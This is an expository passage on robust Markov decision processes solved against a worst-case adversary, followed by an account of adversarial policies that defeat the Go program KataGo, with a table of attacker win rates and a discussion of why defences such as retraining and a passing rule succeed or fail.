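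The algorithm starts with any memoryless policy and uses linear programming to calculate its success probability against the worst adversary. It then looks for an action with a higher worst-case value than the current policy and switches to it. This can miss an improvement that takes more than one step. Suppose a robot has to visit a checkpoint infinitely often, but its policy is to wait next to it. Going there once and then waiting forever still has value 0, so no single change appears to help. The algorithm therefore also checks whether the robot can achieve the goal with probability 1 while staying among states of equal value, which finds the policy of repeatedly returning to the checkpoint forever.

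An alternative is to convert the robust MDP into an ordinary stochastic game in which the adversary chooses a corner of each set, but a set can have exponentially many corners. In tests with a limit of 120 seconds, the new algorithm solved inventory problems with up to about 1,200 states, while the conversion failed at a few hundred. On a grid where each action had at most three outcomes, the conversion was about ten times as fast as the new algorithm.

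The result assumes the sets are known, and Asadi and colleagues leave estimating them from samples to future work. If chance produced the data, confidence intervals can supply the sets. They do not help with a guard who opened the gate throughout training, because the estimated set would leave out or severely limit the move that defeats the robot. An engineer has to add that move using knowledge from outside the samples.

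### Self-play and search in Go

The rules of Go define every move each player may make, but there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any program to solve Go by working backwards from the end of the game. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, instead learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it also runs a tree search, using a neural network to help choose which continuations to examine.

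In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could run its network on any position but could not see its weights, and they followed the ordinary rules. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and trained a second attacker, which won by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

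*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, would remove the weakness. The table shows results from both papers. The number of visits measures how much the defending program searches before each move.

| Attacker | Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-pass attacker | KataGo | No search | 99.9% |
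| Ring attacker | KataGo with the passing rule | No search | 100% |
| Ring attacker | KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring attacker | KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring attacker, not retrained | Vision transformer | 512 | 2.5% |
| Ring attacker, retrained | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Amateurs could beat the attackers. Training the ring attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the early-pass attacker took 0.13 per cent. Human experts learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

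Some idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training does not meet the conditions of those proofs, because it covers only a tiny part of the game. KataGo also trains against a copy of itself, which is unlikely to make moves that the network rates low. A weakness can therefore survive millions of games if both copies misjudge the same kind of position.

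More search helps, but KataGo still lost most games to the ring attacker at 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096. Because the network guides the search, the search can miss the same danger that the network does. KataGo's worst case over all opponents' moves is therefore very different from its results against typical opponents, against whom it remains superhuman.

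Further training has not closed this gap. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. The 2024 paper tested training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

The passing rule worked better against the attack it was meant to stop. It restricts KataGo's own moves in every position, so KataGo can't lose by passing too early, whatever the opponent does. Training against examples of an attack doesn't guarantee a defense against examples left out of the training. Nobody has found a similarly simple rule for the ring attack, where KataGo has to judge whether a large group of stones is in danger.
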